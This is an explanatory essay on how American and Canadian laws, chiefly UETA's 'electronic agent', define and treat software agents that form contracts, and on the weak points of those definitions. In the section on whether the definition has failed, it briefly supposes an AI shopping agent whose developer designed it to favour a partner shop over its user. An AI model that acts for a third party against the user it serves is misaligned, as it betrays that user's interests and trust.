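# Legal definitions of autonomous software agents, and why they keep failing

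## What a legal definition does, and two meanings of "agent"

An autonomous software agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone without that person approving each step. Such programs have traded shares and managed inventory for decades. More recently, companies have begun to sell AI agents, which use an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as booking a trip or buying groceries.

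Legislators have tried to define software agents since the 1990s, when trade moved onto the internet and lawyers doubted whether a deal between two computers bound anybody. American drafters chose the term "electronic agent" in 1999. The European Parliament asked in 2017 for a study of an "electronic person", the European Union's AI Act regulates the "AI system", and drafts of 2026 name AI agents directly. Some of these terms never became law, and some that did have seen little use. Whether that counts as failure depends on what each definition was for, and so on what a definition does in a statute.

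### Definitions and the rules that depend on them

A statutory definition fixes what a word means in a particular text, and that meaning need not be the ordinary one. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for the lawyers who draft federal statutes, uses the Criminal Code's entry for "cattle" as an example of what to avoid, because the entry includes horses, pigs, sheep and goats. The definition still has legal effect, so any offence in the Code that protects cattle also protects goats.

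On its own, though, the entry forbids no act and sets no penalty. Another section has to do that. Drafters deliberately keep definitions separate from such rules. In New South Wales, they put rights and liabilities in their own provisions, and the Parliamentary Counsel's Office's *DP5* (2017) cites Justice McHugh of the High Court of Australia for the principle that a definition does not enact substantive law.

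An operative rule attaches a legal consequence to something, while a scope definition determines which things a law's rules apply to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates the sentence that applies a regulation to AI from the sentence that defines "AI", and argues that legislators should write the first only if they have a good definition. The Canadian guide says that when a term is fundamental to a statute, drafters should consider moving its definition to the front because it determines where the whole statute applies, as they did with "wildlife" in the Canada Wildlife Act.

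How much a legal definition matters depends on the rule that uses it. Suppose a statute defines an "autonomous agent" as software that acts with meaningful independence from its user, and its only operative rule is that a contract is not invalid merely because an autonomous agent took part in making it. If ordinary contract law already upholds contracts that people make through machines, the contract stands whether or not the program meets the definition. The vagueness of "meaningful independence" is then harmless, because no judge has to decide what it means.

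If the rule were instead a $50,000 fine for running an autonomous agent without a licence, the same phrase would decide who pays, and a business could not tell in advance whether it needed the licence. Courts treat that uncertainty as a constitutional defect. Schuett quotes the United States Supreme Court's 1926 objection to statutes so vague that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at their meaning, and notes a similar requirement in the European principle of legal certainty. So a useful check on any definition is to assume that a given program falls outside it and see whether anyone's legal position changes.

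A definition that has no effect in its own statute can acquire one when it is applied to another. Canada's Interpretation Act applies an enactment's definitions to other enactments on the same subject unless a contrary intention appears, and New South Wales drafters sometimes write that a term has the same meaning as in another Act. A loose phrase from a harmless statute can therefore determine whether someone is fined under a different one.

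### The agent in law

"Agent" was a legal term long before it was a computing term. American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees.

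The agent can then bind the principal, within limits. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who is given a document at 3 p.m. and told to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. Nobody mentions a courier or a price, and the assistant picks a $150 courier service over others at $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to choose it, because the test is what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, and the instruction was urgent. If so, the principal must reimburse the cost.

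Agency law also protects outsiders. Under the apparent authority rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent can affect the principal's legal position if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. An agent who hides the principal's existence becomes personally a party to the contract. Agents also owe the principal loyalty and care, and a disloyal agent can lose pay or be liable for damages.

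All of this assumes someone who can consent, owe a duty and pay. The Restatement therefore requires both principal and agent to be persons. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name, which includes human beings, companies and governments but not animals or objects. According to the official commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and "at present" programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) cites an illustration from the Restatement in which a child whose parent allows online shopping can bind the parent as an agent, despite having limited capacity to contract, but the computer cannot because it is not a person.

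Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, reads the words "at present" as allowing for a different rule later, since the commentary had in mind simple programs that follow their instructions, and argues that the law should recognise more independent systems as persons. Seng and Tan think this is unnecessary. Their example is an owner who trains a dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays later. The owner owes for the beer each time the dog goes, but the dog is not an agent, because the owner is buying by means of the dog. Their argument seems right about who owes for the beer, and it removes the most practical reason for giving programs a legal status. It doesn't settle what should happen when the dog brings back something it wasn't trained to fetch, such as champagne.

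### The agent in computing

Computer scientists took up the same word for something else, and had trouble with it from the start. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the young field, report a colleague's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers in AI. They offer a weak notion that most of the field could accept. An agent in this sense has four properties:

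- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of an agent, as a system that its designers conceive in mental terms such as belief and intention. But such terms fit almost anything. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. People find this description absurd only because they already understand switches and gain nothing from it. Whether something counts as an agent then depends partly on how much the observer knows about it, which is awkward for a legal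 test.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions and found no general agreement. They suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind. Under the best-known one, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, anything counts as an agent if one can regard it as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser observed that every program meets this definition if input counts as perception and output counts as action.

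Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker that someone starts by hand typically does not qualify either, though one that corrects text as the user types might. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser readily accept, and they expect any definition to fail in borderline cases. Russell and Norvig had likewise called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Researchers can work with a definition that is unclear in borderline cases, but a court applying a scope definition has to decide whether a system is covered.

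Franklin and Graesser noticed that "agent" has two everyday meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in another's place with permission. They built on the first meaning, while agency law deals with the second. Desai and Riedl compare the two fields and find that the standard computing model has no counterpart to consent or to penalties for exceeding authority, and does not account for whether outsiders know whom the agent represents. The legal idea can still help as an analogy. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems with AI agents, including loyalty and discretion, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work.

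Lawyers saw early that the word "agent" could cause confusion. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, reports that legal writers had until recently avoided the word and written "electronic devices" instead. American and Canadian drafters then gave up avoiding it and adopted "electronic agent". Kerr adds that these programs are not agents in the traditional legal sense, because they are not legal persons.

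### Automatic, autonomous and unattended

Most attempts to single out the new programs distinguish automatic systems, which carry out preset instructions, from autonomous ones, which choose actions that nobody specified in advance. Powell borrows a version of this distinction from a Swedish research programme. In that version, automated systems may do complex things but are mostly designed for orderly surroundings, while autonomous ones cope with events their designers did not foresee.

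Seng and Tan doubt that current programs are autonomous, because people set the goals and the measures of success. They cite the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, in which AlphaGo made a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. They argue that the move, though surprising, still lay within parameters that people had defined. This is a good argument against crediting the program with a mind, but a weaker one against the contrast itself, because people specified the aim of winning but not the move. Desai and Riedl see a further change with AI agents that run on language models. Older software has a finite list of possible responses, even if the list is too long to test, whereas a language model has no such list. Measuring autonomy is a separate and harder problem.

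A third idea, that nobody is watching, often gets mixed in. Wooldridge and Jennings use "autonomy" to cover both the absence of human intervention and the program's control over its own actions. But a machine can run unattended for years without choosing anything, and a program that makes every choice may still have to wait for a human to approve the action. The six examples used to test each definition from here on separate the two ideas.

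| Example | What it does | Automatic or autonomous | Does its operator or user review each deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Releases the item a customer selects, at a posted price | Automatic | No |
| Factory reordering system | Orders more of a part when stock falls to a preset level | Automatic | No |
| Online shop | Accepts customers' orders and charges their cards | Automatic | No |
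| Trading program | Buys and sells securities within limits its owner sets | Either, depending on whether it follows fixed rules or a learned model | No |
| AI shopping agent that asks | Searches, compares and fills a basket, then waits for approval | Autonomous | Yes, before payment |
| AI shopping agent that does not ask | Does the same and pays | Autonomous | No |

The final case has already happened. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* column by Geoffrey Fowler, whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

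None of the six is an agent under the Restatement, because none is a person. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the reordering system qualifies for the same reason as the thermostat. It reads the stock level and places an order, and the delivery changes the next reading. The trading program and both shopping agents qualify as well. A legislator who wants to cover only the shopping agents therefore cannot use either existing meaning of "agent".

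### How a definition can fail

A legal definition can fail in two ways that may have nothing to do with its wording. The legislature may never enact it, perhaps because of a dispute over another part of the bill. Or it may be enacted but redundant, because the general law gives the same answer without it, as with the contract rule in the invented statute. Redundancy is a mild failure, and a drafter who wanted only to reassure traders might not consider it a failure.

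The other four concern fit, for which Schuett's list of requirements for legal definitions is the most systematic. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett finds both faults in existing definitions of AI. Definitions based on achieving goals cover game-playing programs that threaten nobody, but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals.

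Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on the rule that uses it. The definition "software that sells goods for its operator" covers the vending machine and the online shop but not the two shopping agents, which only buy. A rule confirming that machine-made sales are valid should cover the vending machine and the online shop. For a rule that makes operators of unpredictable software carry insurance, including those two is over-inclusion, and leaving out the shopping agents is under-inclusion. Limiting the insurance rule to software that pays without asking would cover one shopping agent but miss the other, which can still present a poor choice that a hurried user approves.

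A definition can also be too unclear or impractical to apply. Schuett's criteria here are precision, understandability and practicability, and the last is easy to overlook. A definition based on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, might be clear, but courts could not run the test in every case.

Finally, a definition can become outdated as technology changes. Schuett considers existing definitions of AI flexible enough, since some have lasted for decades, but these same definitions are not precise enough. The Canadian guide recommends generic wording so that a term's meaning can develop, which also makes a definition more durable but less precise. Detailed wording is more precise but can go out of date sooner. For example, a definition limited to programs with a finite list of possible responses would have covered the trading software of the 1990s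 but would miss a shopping agent that runs on a language model.

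## "Electronic agent": the American definition of 1999

The American definition is part of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), usually called UETA, a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws recommended to every state. It was written mainly to remove obstacles created by paper requirements. Many state laws required a written document or a signature, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 that made people keep their cancelled cheques, which held back banks that wanted to automate. UETA allows an electronic record or signature to replace a paper one and otherwise leaves contract law as it was. The drafters wrote that it is "NOT a general contracting statute". It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although their conduct can be enough to show agreement.

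Companies had begun to let their computers order from each other, a practice called electronic data interchange. Fischer (1997), in *Computers as Agents*, reports that 10,000 companies in the United States and Canada used it by the end of 1993, and that Wal-Mart, K-Mart and the three big American car makers required it of their suppliers. Often nobody at either company knew about a particular order. Lawyers usually describe a contract as an agreement between people, so it was unclear whether these orders formed contracts.

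### Why machine-made contracts seemed doubtful

Regular trading partners could avoid the problem by signing a framework agreement in advance, but strangers who met online had no such agreement. *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) describes a hypothetical buyer who has never dealt with a widget seller before and asks the seller's computer for a price. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a formula it developed itself, accepts the buyer's order, ships the goods and debits the buyer's bank account, and the seller never learns of the sale.

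A contract traditionally needs two parties, an agreement, an intention to be legally bound and an exchange of value. The buyer's order is probably an offer, and the computer's reply looks like an acceptance, but it is hard to say whose intention the reply expresses. The computer is not a person and cannot be a party, and the seller knows nothing about the sale. One could still find the seller's intention in the stored program if it has a fixed instruction to accept any offer above a certain price, just as a vending machine's mechanism embodies its owner's terms. This approach works badly for a program that has rewritten its own instructions.

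Allen and Widdison concluded that, under the traditional rules, courts would uphold the first kind of sale and refuse to enforce the second. They saw no commercial sense in this, because the buyer may not be able to tell which kind of computer is at the other end and has no reason to care.

One solution was to treat everything the computer sends as the owner's own message, as if the computer were a telephone. Allen and Widdison called this "unnecessarily harsh", because it would bind owners to messages that nobody expected. If a drinks machine gives two drinks for the price of one, the buyer cannot seriously argue that the owner has decided to halve the price. Allen and Widdison thought courts were more likely to accept an owner's general intention to be bound by whatever the computer agrees to. The law already treats people who sign contracts without reading them in much the same way.

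### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 2(6) of UETA defines an electronic agent, roughly, as any automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review.

- "A computer program or an electronic or other automated means". UETA defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about a certain result. One could argue that a language model, which gets its behaviour from training, is not a set of instructions. The argument leads nowhere, because the model is an automated means in any case.
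- "Used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances". UETA leaves "independently" undefined, and a reader today might think it refers to programs that make their own choices. The drafters' comment supports a weaker meaning, which is that the program can deal with others, once a party has activated it, "without further attention of that party". The word "used" also matters, since it implies a user to whom the program belongs or answers.
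- "In whole or in part". A program qualifies even if it handles only part of the action or the response.
- "Without review or action by an individual". This is the part that excludes things, and it concerns people, not the program.

The last phrase leaves open who the individual is and when they must be absent. If a customer typing an order into a website counted, no online shop would be an electronic agent. But the drafters give a bookseller's website as an example of one, so the individual must be someone on the side of the party that uses the program. Somebody always starts the program, so the phrase only makes sense if it refers to the time of the transaction.

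Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent by whether it runs unattended, not by whether it is automatic or autonomous. A program that chooses its own strategy and a program that follows one fixed rule both qualify if nobody is watching.

### The six examples and the approval click

| Example | Electronic agent under section 2(6)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Yes | It is an automated means, and nobody on the owner's side reviews the sale |
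| Factory reordering system | Yes | The drafters use a car maker's ordering computer as an example |
| Online shop | Yes | The drafters use a bookseller's website as an example |
| Trading program | Yes | It makes no difference whether its rules are fixed or learned |
| AI shopping agent that asks | Unclear | The user approves the purchase but not the steps before it |
| AI shopping agent that does not ask | Yes | Nobody reviews the purchase |

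Although old coin-operated vending machines fit the definition, UETA's contract rules cover only transactions conducted at least partly by electronic means or electronic records. A purely mechanical machine therefore remains under ordinary contract law, but adding a card reader brings it under UETA.

The shopping agent that asks the user to approve the basket is harder to classify, because the wording supports either answer. The user's click is "action by an individual", even if the user hasn't read what is in the basket, so the program is not an electronic agent as far as the purchase goes. But nobody reviewed the search or the choice of products, and a program that acts unreviewed "in part" may still qualify.

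For most purposes, courts do not need to choose between them, because the contract rules in section 14 give the same result either way. These rules apply to an "automated transaction", which section 2(2) defines as one in which no individual ordinarily reviews the acts or records of one or both parties. In the drafters' example, a car maker's computer orders parts from a supplier. If the supplier's computer confirms the order, both sides are automated. If one of the supplier's employees reads and accepts it, only the car maker's side is automated, but the transaction still qualifies as an automated transaction.

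### Contracts formed by machines

Section 14 has three rules. Under the first, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms they reached. Under the second, an electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, including when the individual takes a step that he or she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. The third leaves the contract's terms to the law that would otherwise govern them. Legislatures have adopted these rules with little change. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, for example, is almost identical.

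Suppose a shopping agent buys running shoes from an online shop without asking its user for approval. The shopping agent and the shop's website are both electronic agents, so the first rule applies. If the user has to click to approve the purchase, an individual is dealing with the shop's electronic agent, so the second rule applies. If a shop employee also reads each order, two people have made a contract in the ordinary way and neither rule is needed. There can be a contract in all three cases, so the approval click only changes which rule applies. The definition has more effect when an individual makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, because section 10 sometimes allows that person to undo the deal.

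Under section 14, a contract "may be formed" by machines. This removes one objection to a contract but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The drafters describe a visitor who enters a website without giving a name or agreeing to anything, and who may have no legal relationship with its owner. They think a different visitor should be bound, one who reads that the information is for personal use only, clicks to agree, and later uses it for something else.

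They also addressed the puzzle about the widget seller. According to their comment on section 14, nobody can defeat a contract by arguing that no human intended it at the time, because the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is close to the solution Allen and Widdison expected from the courts, in which the decision to put the computer to work supplies the intention for each later sale.

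How much section 14 added to existing law is debatable. The drafters wrote that it "confirms" that machines can form contracts, and courts had already upheld at least some such contracts. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), which Allen and Widdison discuss, a motorist let his insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian, and then sent a cheque to reinstate the policy retroactively. The company's clerks could not enter the accident into the computer, which later sent a notice that the policy was in force. The court held the insurer to the notice and attributed the mistakes to its staff.

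That reasoning can apply when people have left something out of a program, but it is harder to apply when a program has worked out its own pricing formula. If Allen and Widdison were right that the widget sale would be unenforceable under the old law, section 14 is nearly redundant for simple ordering systems and matters mainly for programs that learn.

### "Autonomously, and not just automatically"

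The drafters attached official comments to the model law, which courts can consult although they are not part of the rules. Comment 5, on the definition of "electronic agent", classes the program as a machine and a "tool" of the person who employs it. People are generally responsible for the results of using their tools, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". But the comment adds that this tool, unlike a hammer, can start and carry on dealings with other parties within the limits of its programming.

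The drafters assumed that an electronic agent stays within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". But they thought it "conceivable that, within the useful life of this Act", computers would learn to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". To explain this, they quoted Allen and Widdison's description of machines that learn from experience, change their own instructions and devise new ones. If such machines appeared, the drafters wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

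The comment was more cautious than its source. Three years earlier, Allen and Widdison had written that autonomous computers "are now emerging" and had cited reports of neural networks that picked stocks for pension funds.

It is hard to see what a court should do with the drafters' suggestion, since Section 2(6) does not mention preset programming and its wording already covers programs that learn. The drafters may have worried that a judge would read their assumption of preset programming into the definition and exclude such programs. If so, the comment is a sensible precaution.

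Or they may have meant that courts could one day treat these programs as more than tools. But a different reading of the definition would not achieve that, because the legal consequences come from section 14 and from the law on who is responsible for a machine's acts, which section 9 leaves mostly unchanged. A judge who decided that a shopping agent had a will of its own would still have to find that it was "an automated means" that someone had used without review.

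### Where the term came from, and where it went

Fischer traces the term "electronic agent" not to UETA but to the earlier revision of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales of goods. The October 1995 draft already had rules for electronic contracts but did not use the term. The July 1996 draft added it to describe a computer program that a party designed, selected or programmed to start or answer electronic messages or performances "without review by an individual".

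The 1996 definition had a second sentence, which UETA lacks. It said that an electronic agent acts within the scope of its agency if what it does is consistent with the functions its user intended. This resembles the limits on a human agent's authority. A shopping agent that bought 101 boxes of dog food for a customer who wanted two would presumably have exceeded that scope. The drafters were undecided about how far to take the comparison. A September 1996 note to a companion draft on licences said that courts might come to treat an electronic agent as "equivalent in all respects to a human agent", but the draft itself did not go that far. In 1999, UETA kept the word "agent", but its drafters described an electronic agent as a tool.

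Fischer wanted the drafters to go further and openly apply agency law to contracts that computers make without human input. He argued that a computer does not depart from its instructions unless there is a system error, so the law could borrow the rules about how agents bind principals and leave out the rules about agents who misunderstand or disobey. This suited the reordering systems of the time, but not a shopping agent that misreads a request, for which the rules he left out would be the most relevant.

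Kerr records that drafts of UETA used "electronic device" until July 1998. The drafters then switched to "electronic agent", partly to match the licensing draft and partly because they considered it a "near term of art". Two other laws soon used the new term as well.

| Text | What can be an electronic agent | "Independently"? | When a human must be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales-law draft (1996) | A computer program | No | Not stated |
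| UETA (1999) | A program or other automated means | Yes | Not stated |
| Canadian uniform act (1999) | A program or any electronic means | No | At the time of the response or action |
| E-SIGN (2000) | A program or other automated means | Yes | At the time of the action or response |

E-SIGN is the federal law on electronic signatures, and its definitions took effect on October 1, 2000 (U.S. Code). Its definition of "electronic agent" is the same as UETA's, with a few words about timing added at the end (FindLaw). *ESIGN & the UETA* (Whitaker, 2001) calls the difference non-material, which seems right, since UETA's definition makes sense only with the same limit read into it. Under E-SIGN, a contract cannot be denied effect solely because an electronic agent was involved, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person to be bound.

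The Uniform Law Conference of Canada dropped "independently" and still covered much the same machines, which suggests that the word adds little in UETA. It also dropped "or action", so only "review by a natural person" excludes a program from the definition. A user who approves a basket without looking at it has arguably not reviewed anything, so the shopping agent remains an electronic agent in Canada, whereas under the American text the click alone may be enough to exclude it. Again the difference hardly matters, because the Canadian act also upholds contracts between two electronic agents and between an electronic agent and a person.

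All the common-law provinces, Yukon and Nunavut have enacted the Canadian model, according to Slaw's *Electronic Real Estate Transactions*. Ontario did so through its *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*.

### Kerr's objection

Kerr wrote a study paper on autonomous devices for the Canadian drafters, as Slaw mentions, and took part in their debates. Although he pointed out that these programs are not agents in the legal sense, he later recalled being on the winning side when the working group chose the name "electronic agent". He lost the next argument, over whether such a program should count as more than an instrument.

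He objected that the drafters had borrowed a word from agency law but none of the law itself. The notes to the Canadian act say so openly: "An electronic agent is a tool, not an agent in law." The word can still mislead, because people who know agency law expect an agent's power to have limits, and neither UETA nor the Canadian act sets any for electronic agents.

Kerr's main complaint about UETA was that it has a rule for people who press the wrong key, but none for a program that malfunctions, or that works properly and does something its user never foresaw or authorised. He thought this gap could lead to unjust results and make merchants reluctant to use programs with unlimited power to bind them. Of the proposals he compared, only the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which grew out of the licensing draft, made an exception for "electronic mistake", and it left that term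 undefined.

Merchants and technology companies have adopted software agents, but carefully. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, written around the start of 2026, describes shopping features from OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon, and finds that providers of such tools use confirmation prompts, purchase limits and disclaimers to reduce their legal risk. These precautions fit Kerr's worry about unlimited power, though companies would have other reasons to stop their software from buying the wrong thing.

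Kerr also doubted that the law could treat these programs as vending machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that, in traditional terms, the owner of a machine makes an offer by holding it ready, and the customer accepts by putting in money. Kerr replied that people who use AI systems to trade do not know when the system will make an offer or what the offer will be, so calling them the "offerors" is a fiction. This is a problem for contract theory, but less of one for UETA, because section 14 allows the contract without requiring anyone to identify the offeror. Who made the offer can still matter when the parties disagree about terms, which UETA leaves to ordinary law.

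### Whether the definition has failed

The 1999 definition has at least been widely adopted. Every state except New York has enacted UETA, as has the District of Columbia. New York's own electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents, although the law firm Proskauer thinks courts there could use E-SIGN to fill the gap.

Recent commentators mostly agree that the definition covers AI agents, but with different degrees of confidence. The Future of Privacy Forum calls it broad and technology-neutral and concludes that AI shopping agents can probably make binding deals for their users, though many do not yet operate fully independently because they ask for confirmation. Proskauer wrote in 2025 that such tools "arguably qualify", but expected that a court might find little binding authority on disputes over their mistakes because the technology is so new. Both analyses rely mainly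 on the text and the comments.

Proskauer sees two weak points, both in the comments. The first is the idea that intention comes from the "programing and use" of the machine, which assumes that the programmer and the user want the same thing. A car maker in 1999 could set its ordering software to its own requirements, but someone who uses an AI shopping agent today did not program it, and the developer might have designed it to favour a shop it has a commercial deal with. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch would shift liability from the user to the developer, but expects larger ones to raise harder questions. The mismatch does not obviously undermine the contract with the shop, which may not know that the agent favours it.

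The second is the claim that a tool has no volition. Proskauer suggests that an AI tool might one day have a good deal, and that UETA does not provide for actions that come from the tool's own intent. If a tool did gain volition, the drafters' reason for holding users responsible would be weaker. But the tool would still meet the definition, and section 14 would still allow it to form a contract.

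So the definition has served its drafters' purpose fairly well. It is very broad, but that does no harm when the rule only establishes that a contract can be valid. Its uncertainty about the approval click rarely matters, for the same reason. The definition has also lasted, because it describes the absence of a person and does not depend on how the program works.

Those qualities would be defects in a different kind of law. If a legislature used the definition in a rule requiring operators of unpredictable software to carry insurance, the rule would cover every online shop, but the company behind an AI shopping agent could argue that an approval button exempted the agent.

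## The sales-law amendments that were withdrawn

American drafters attached stricter rules to the 1999 definition of an electronic agent in a set of amendments that no state enacted. The amendments were to Article 2, which covers sales of goods, of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a collection of model laws on commercial transactions.

Two private bodies sponsor the UCC and approve each new text: the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, practising lawyers and academics, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which also produced UETA. A text becomes law in a state only if the state's legislature enacts it, and the legislature can change the text or ignore it. Nevada enacted Article 2 in 1965 and had not substantially revised it by 2005, according to the summary attached to the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 200* (2005).

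*Amended Article 2* (Henning, 2009) points out that Article 2 predates electronic contracts and the sale of products that combine goods and software. The sponsors began a revision with a study group in 1987 and appointed a drafting committee in 1991.

### Article 2B and UCITA

The term "electronic agent" did not stay long in the new Article 2. Fischer notes that the draft of August 1, 1996 left out the rules on electronic contracts and referred readers to Article 2B, a proposed article on software licences.

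Article 2B was already controversial, mainly because of the terms that software companies packed inside the box. A critic told Washington Technology (1997) that the draft removed protection from consumers and small businesses. She said the maker of a badly designed program for tracking prescription drugs, for example, could avoid paying for the harm it caused. A defender replied that the draft would make no difference in that case.

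Minnesota legislators introduced a version, *HF 2200*, in the 1997–98 session, before the sponsors had finished. The bill repeats the July 1996 definition of an electronic agent but omits its sentence about the "scope of its agency". It also excludes common carriers, presumably so that a network company does not count as an electronic agent just because it carries other people's messages.

In 1999 the sponsors decided that the law of software licences was too unsettled for the UCC, so the National Conference issued the text separately as the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA). Its definition covers any automated means that someone uses independently "on the person's behalf", if no individual reviews the action or takes part at the time. The phrase "on the person's behalf" comes from agency law, but the main condition is the same as in UETA.

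Only Maryland and Virginia enacted UCITA. Its opponents, including a well-funded coalition called AFFECT, stalled it elsewhere. They also persuaded several states, among them West Virginia, North Carolina and Iowa, to pass what lawyers called "bombshelter" statutes, which invalidate contract clauses that choose UCITA as the governing law. Henning takes the lack of complaints and lawsuits in Maryland and Virginia as a sign that the act works well there, but it could also mean that few people rely on it.

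UCITA is more definite than UETA about when a contract exists. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), which was still in force in July 2026, provides that if two electronic agents act in ways that indicate acceptance of an offer, "a contract is formed". A court may grant relief if fraud or "electronic mistake" caused those actions. When an individual deals with an electronic agent, a contract also "is formed" under certain conditions, but that part of the section has no relief clause. The sales amendments borrowed from this second part.

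### The same definition with stricter rules

The electronic agent returned to Article 2 in the amendments that the sponsors completed in May 2003. The definition, in section 2-103(1)(g), is UETA's. Nevada's bill reproduces it with one change, "natural person" for "individual". At least four rules depended on it:

- **Formation.** Under section 2-204(4), a contract "may be formed" by two electronic agents, as in UETA. It "may be formed" by an electronic agent and an individual too, but a further sentence makes the result firmer. A contract "is formed" if the individual takes a step that he or she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal or indicate acceptance of an offer.
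- **Terms.** Under section 2-211(4), a contract between an individual and an electronic agent does not include the individual's own terms if he or she had reason to know that the machine could not react to them. UETA has no such rule.
- **Attribution.** Under section 2-212, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was the act of that person or of "the person's electronic agent". The matching section of UETA mentions only the act of the person.
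- **Conspicuous terms.** Sales law requires some terms, such as certain warranty disclaimers, to be conspicuous. A term meant for a machine would pass if a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could take it into account without human review.

Suppose a buyer orders a $600 camera from a web shop. She types in the delivery instructions field that she is buying the camera only if she can return it within 60 days. The site does not process what she types there. It charges her card, and the shop ships the camera. When she first switches it on, the screen shows the shop's terms, including a ban on suing the shop in court, and the camera will not work until she presses "I accept".

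| Event | UETA and existing sales law | The 2003 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the order button | A contract may exist, and almost certainly does | A contract exists |
| She adds a 60-day return term | Open to argument | The term drops out if she had reason to know the site could not react to it |
| She presses "I accept" on the camera | Courts disagree about whether the shop's terms bind her | Still uncertain, but the shop has a better argument |

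The two texts differ little in practice on the order button, but more on the return term. UETA leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary law, so the buyer can argue that her order was an offer that included the 60-day return term and that the shop accepted it by shipping. The shop can reply that nobody would expect a delivery box to change the terms of sale. The amendments would have settled the question in the shop's favor, since most people know that they can't negotiate with a shop through the delivery box on its website.

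The screen on the camera raises a problem that had divided courts since the 1990s, which is whether terms that arrive with a product bind the buyer. In *Hill v. Gateway* (1997), a federal appeals court held that buyers had accepted the terms packed with a computer because they did not return it within thirty days. A federal court in Kansas rejected that reasoning in 2000, in another case against Gateway. Braucher (2007), in *Under the Surrounding Circumstances*, feared that the words "is formed" would help sellers in such disputes. Section 2-204(4) did not specify when the individual had to act, so a shop could argue that pressing "I accept" after delivery formed a contract on the shop's terms. Braucher conceded that a sensible court could answer that the parties already had a contract. The official comments left the terms to section 2-207 and did not side with either case.

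The result changes again if the buyer uses an AI shopping agent that sends the same note about returns. If the shopping agent pays without asking her, two electronic agents have made the contract. Section 2-211(4) covers only contracts between an electronic agent and an individual, so it does not apply, and she can still argue for the 60 days. If she approves the purchase with a click, the shop can say that it dealt with an individual and that her term is not part of the contract. The legal status of the approval click is uncertain. This rarely matters under UETA, but under the amendments she could have lost the right to return the camera because of it.

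Section 2-211(4) would also have protected shops less once they began selling through language models. In 2003 a typical website could react only to the fields its designer had provided. A language model can read a request for 60 days and agree to it or refuse, so customers would have less reason to think that the machine could not react. The test for conspicuous terms, by contrast, would have become easier for shops to meet, even with a disclaimer that the human buyer never saw. A buyer's reordering system from the 1990s might miss a disclaimer outside the data fields it was built to read, but a language model can process almost any plain text.

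### Redundant, or tilted towards sellers

Braucher wanted the sponsors to delete the electronic provisions. Her first reason was that other laws already made them redundant. E-SIGN applied to practically every sale of goods, and 48 jurisdictions had enacted UETA by early 2007.

The amendments copied some parts of UETA and left out others, including the requirement that both parties agree to deal electronically and a rule for messages that bounce back to the sender. According to UETA's comments, if the states adopted a revised Article 2, UETA was expected to apply to sales only as far as the new article provided. A court might therefore have decided that the missing parts no longer applied to sales. The amendments also omitted UETA's section 10, so a customer who pressed the wrong key might have lost the chance to undo the order.

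Braucher thought the attribution rule pointless, because no one had ever worried that a typed document belonged to the typewriter. Her criticism of its wording was less convincing. She contrasted "attributable" in UETA, which leaves a court some room, with "is attributed" in section 2-212, which leaves none. But section 2-212 also contains "attributable", both in her own quotation and in Nevada's bill.

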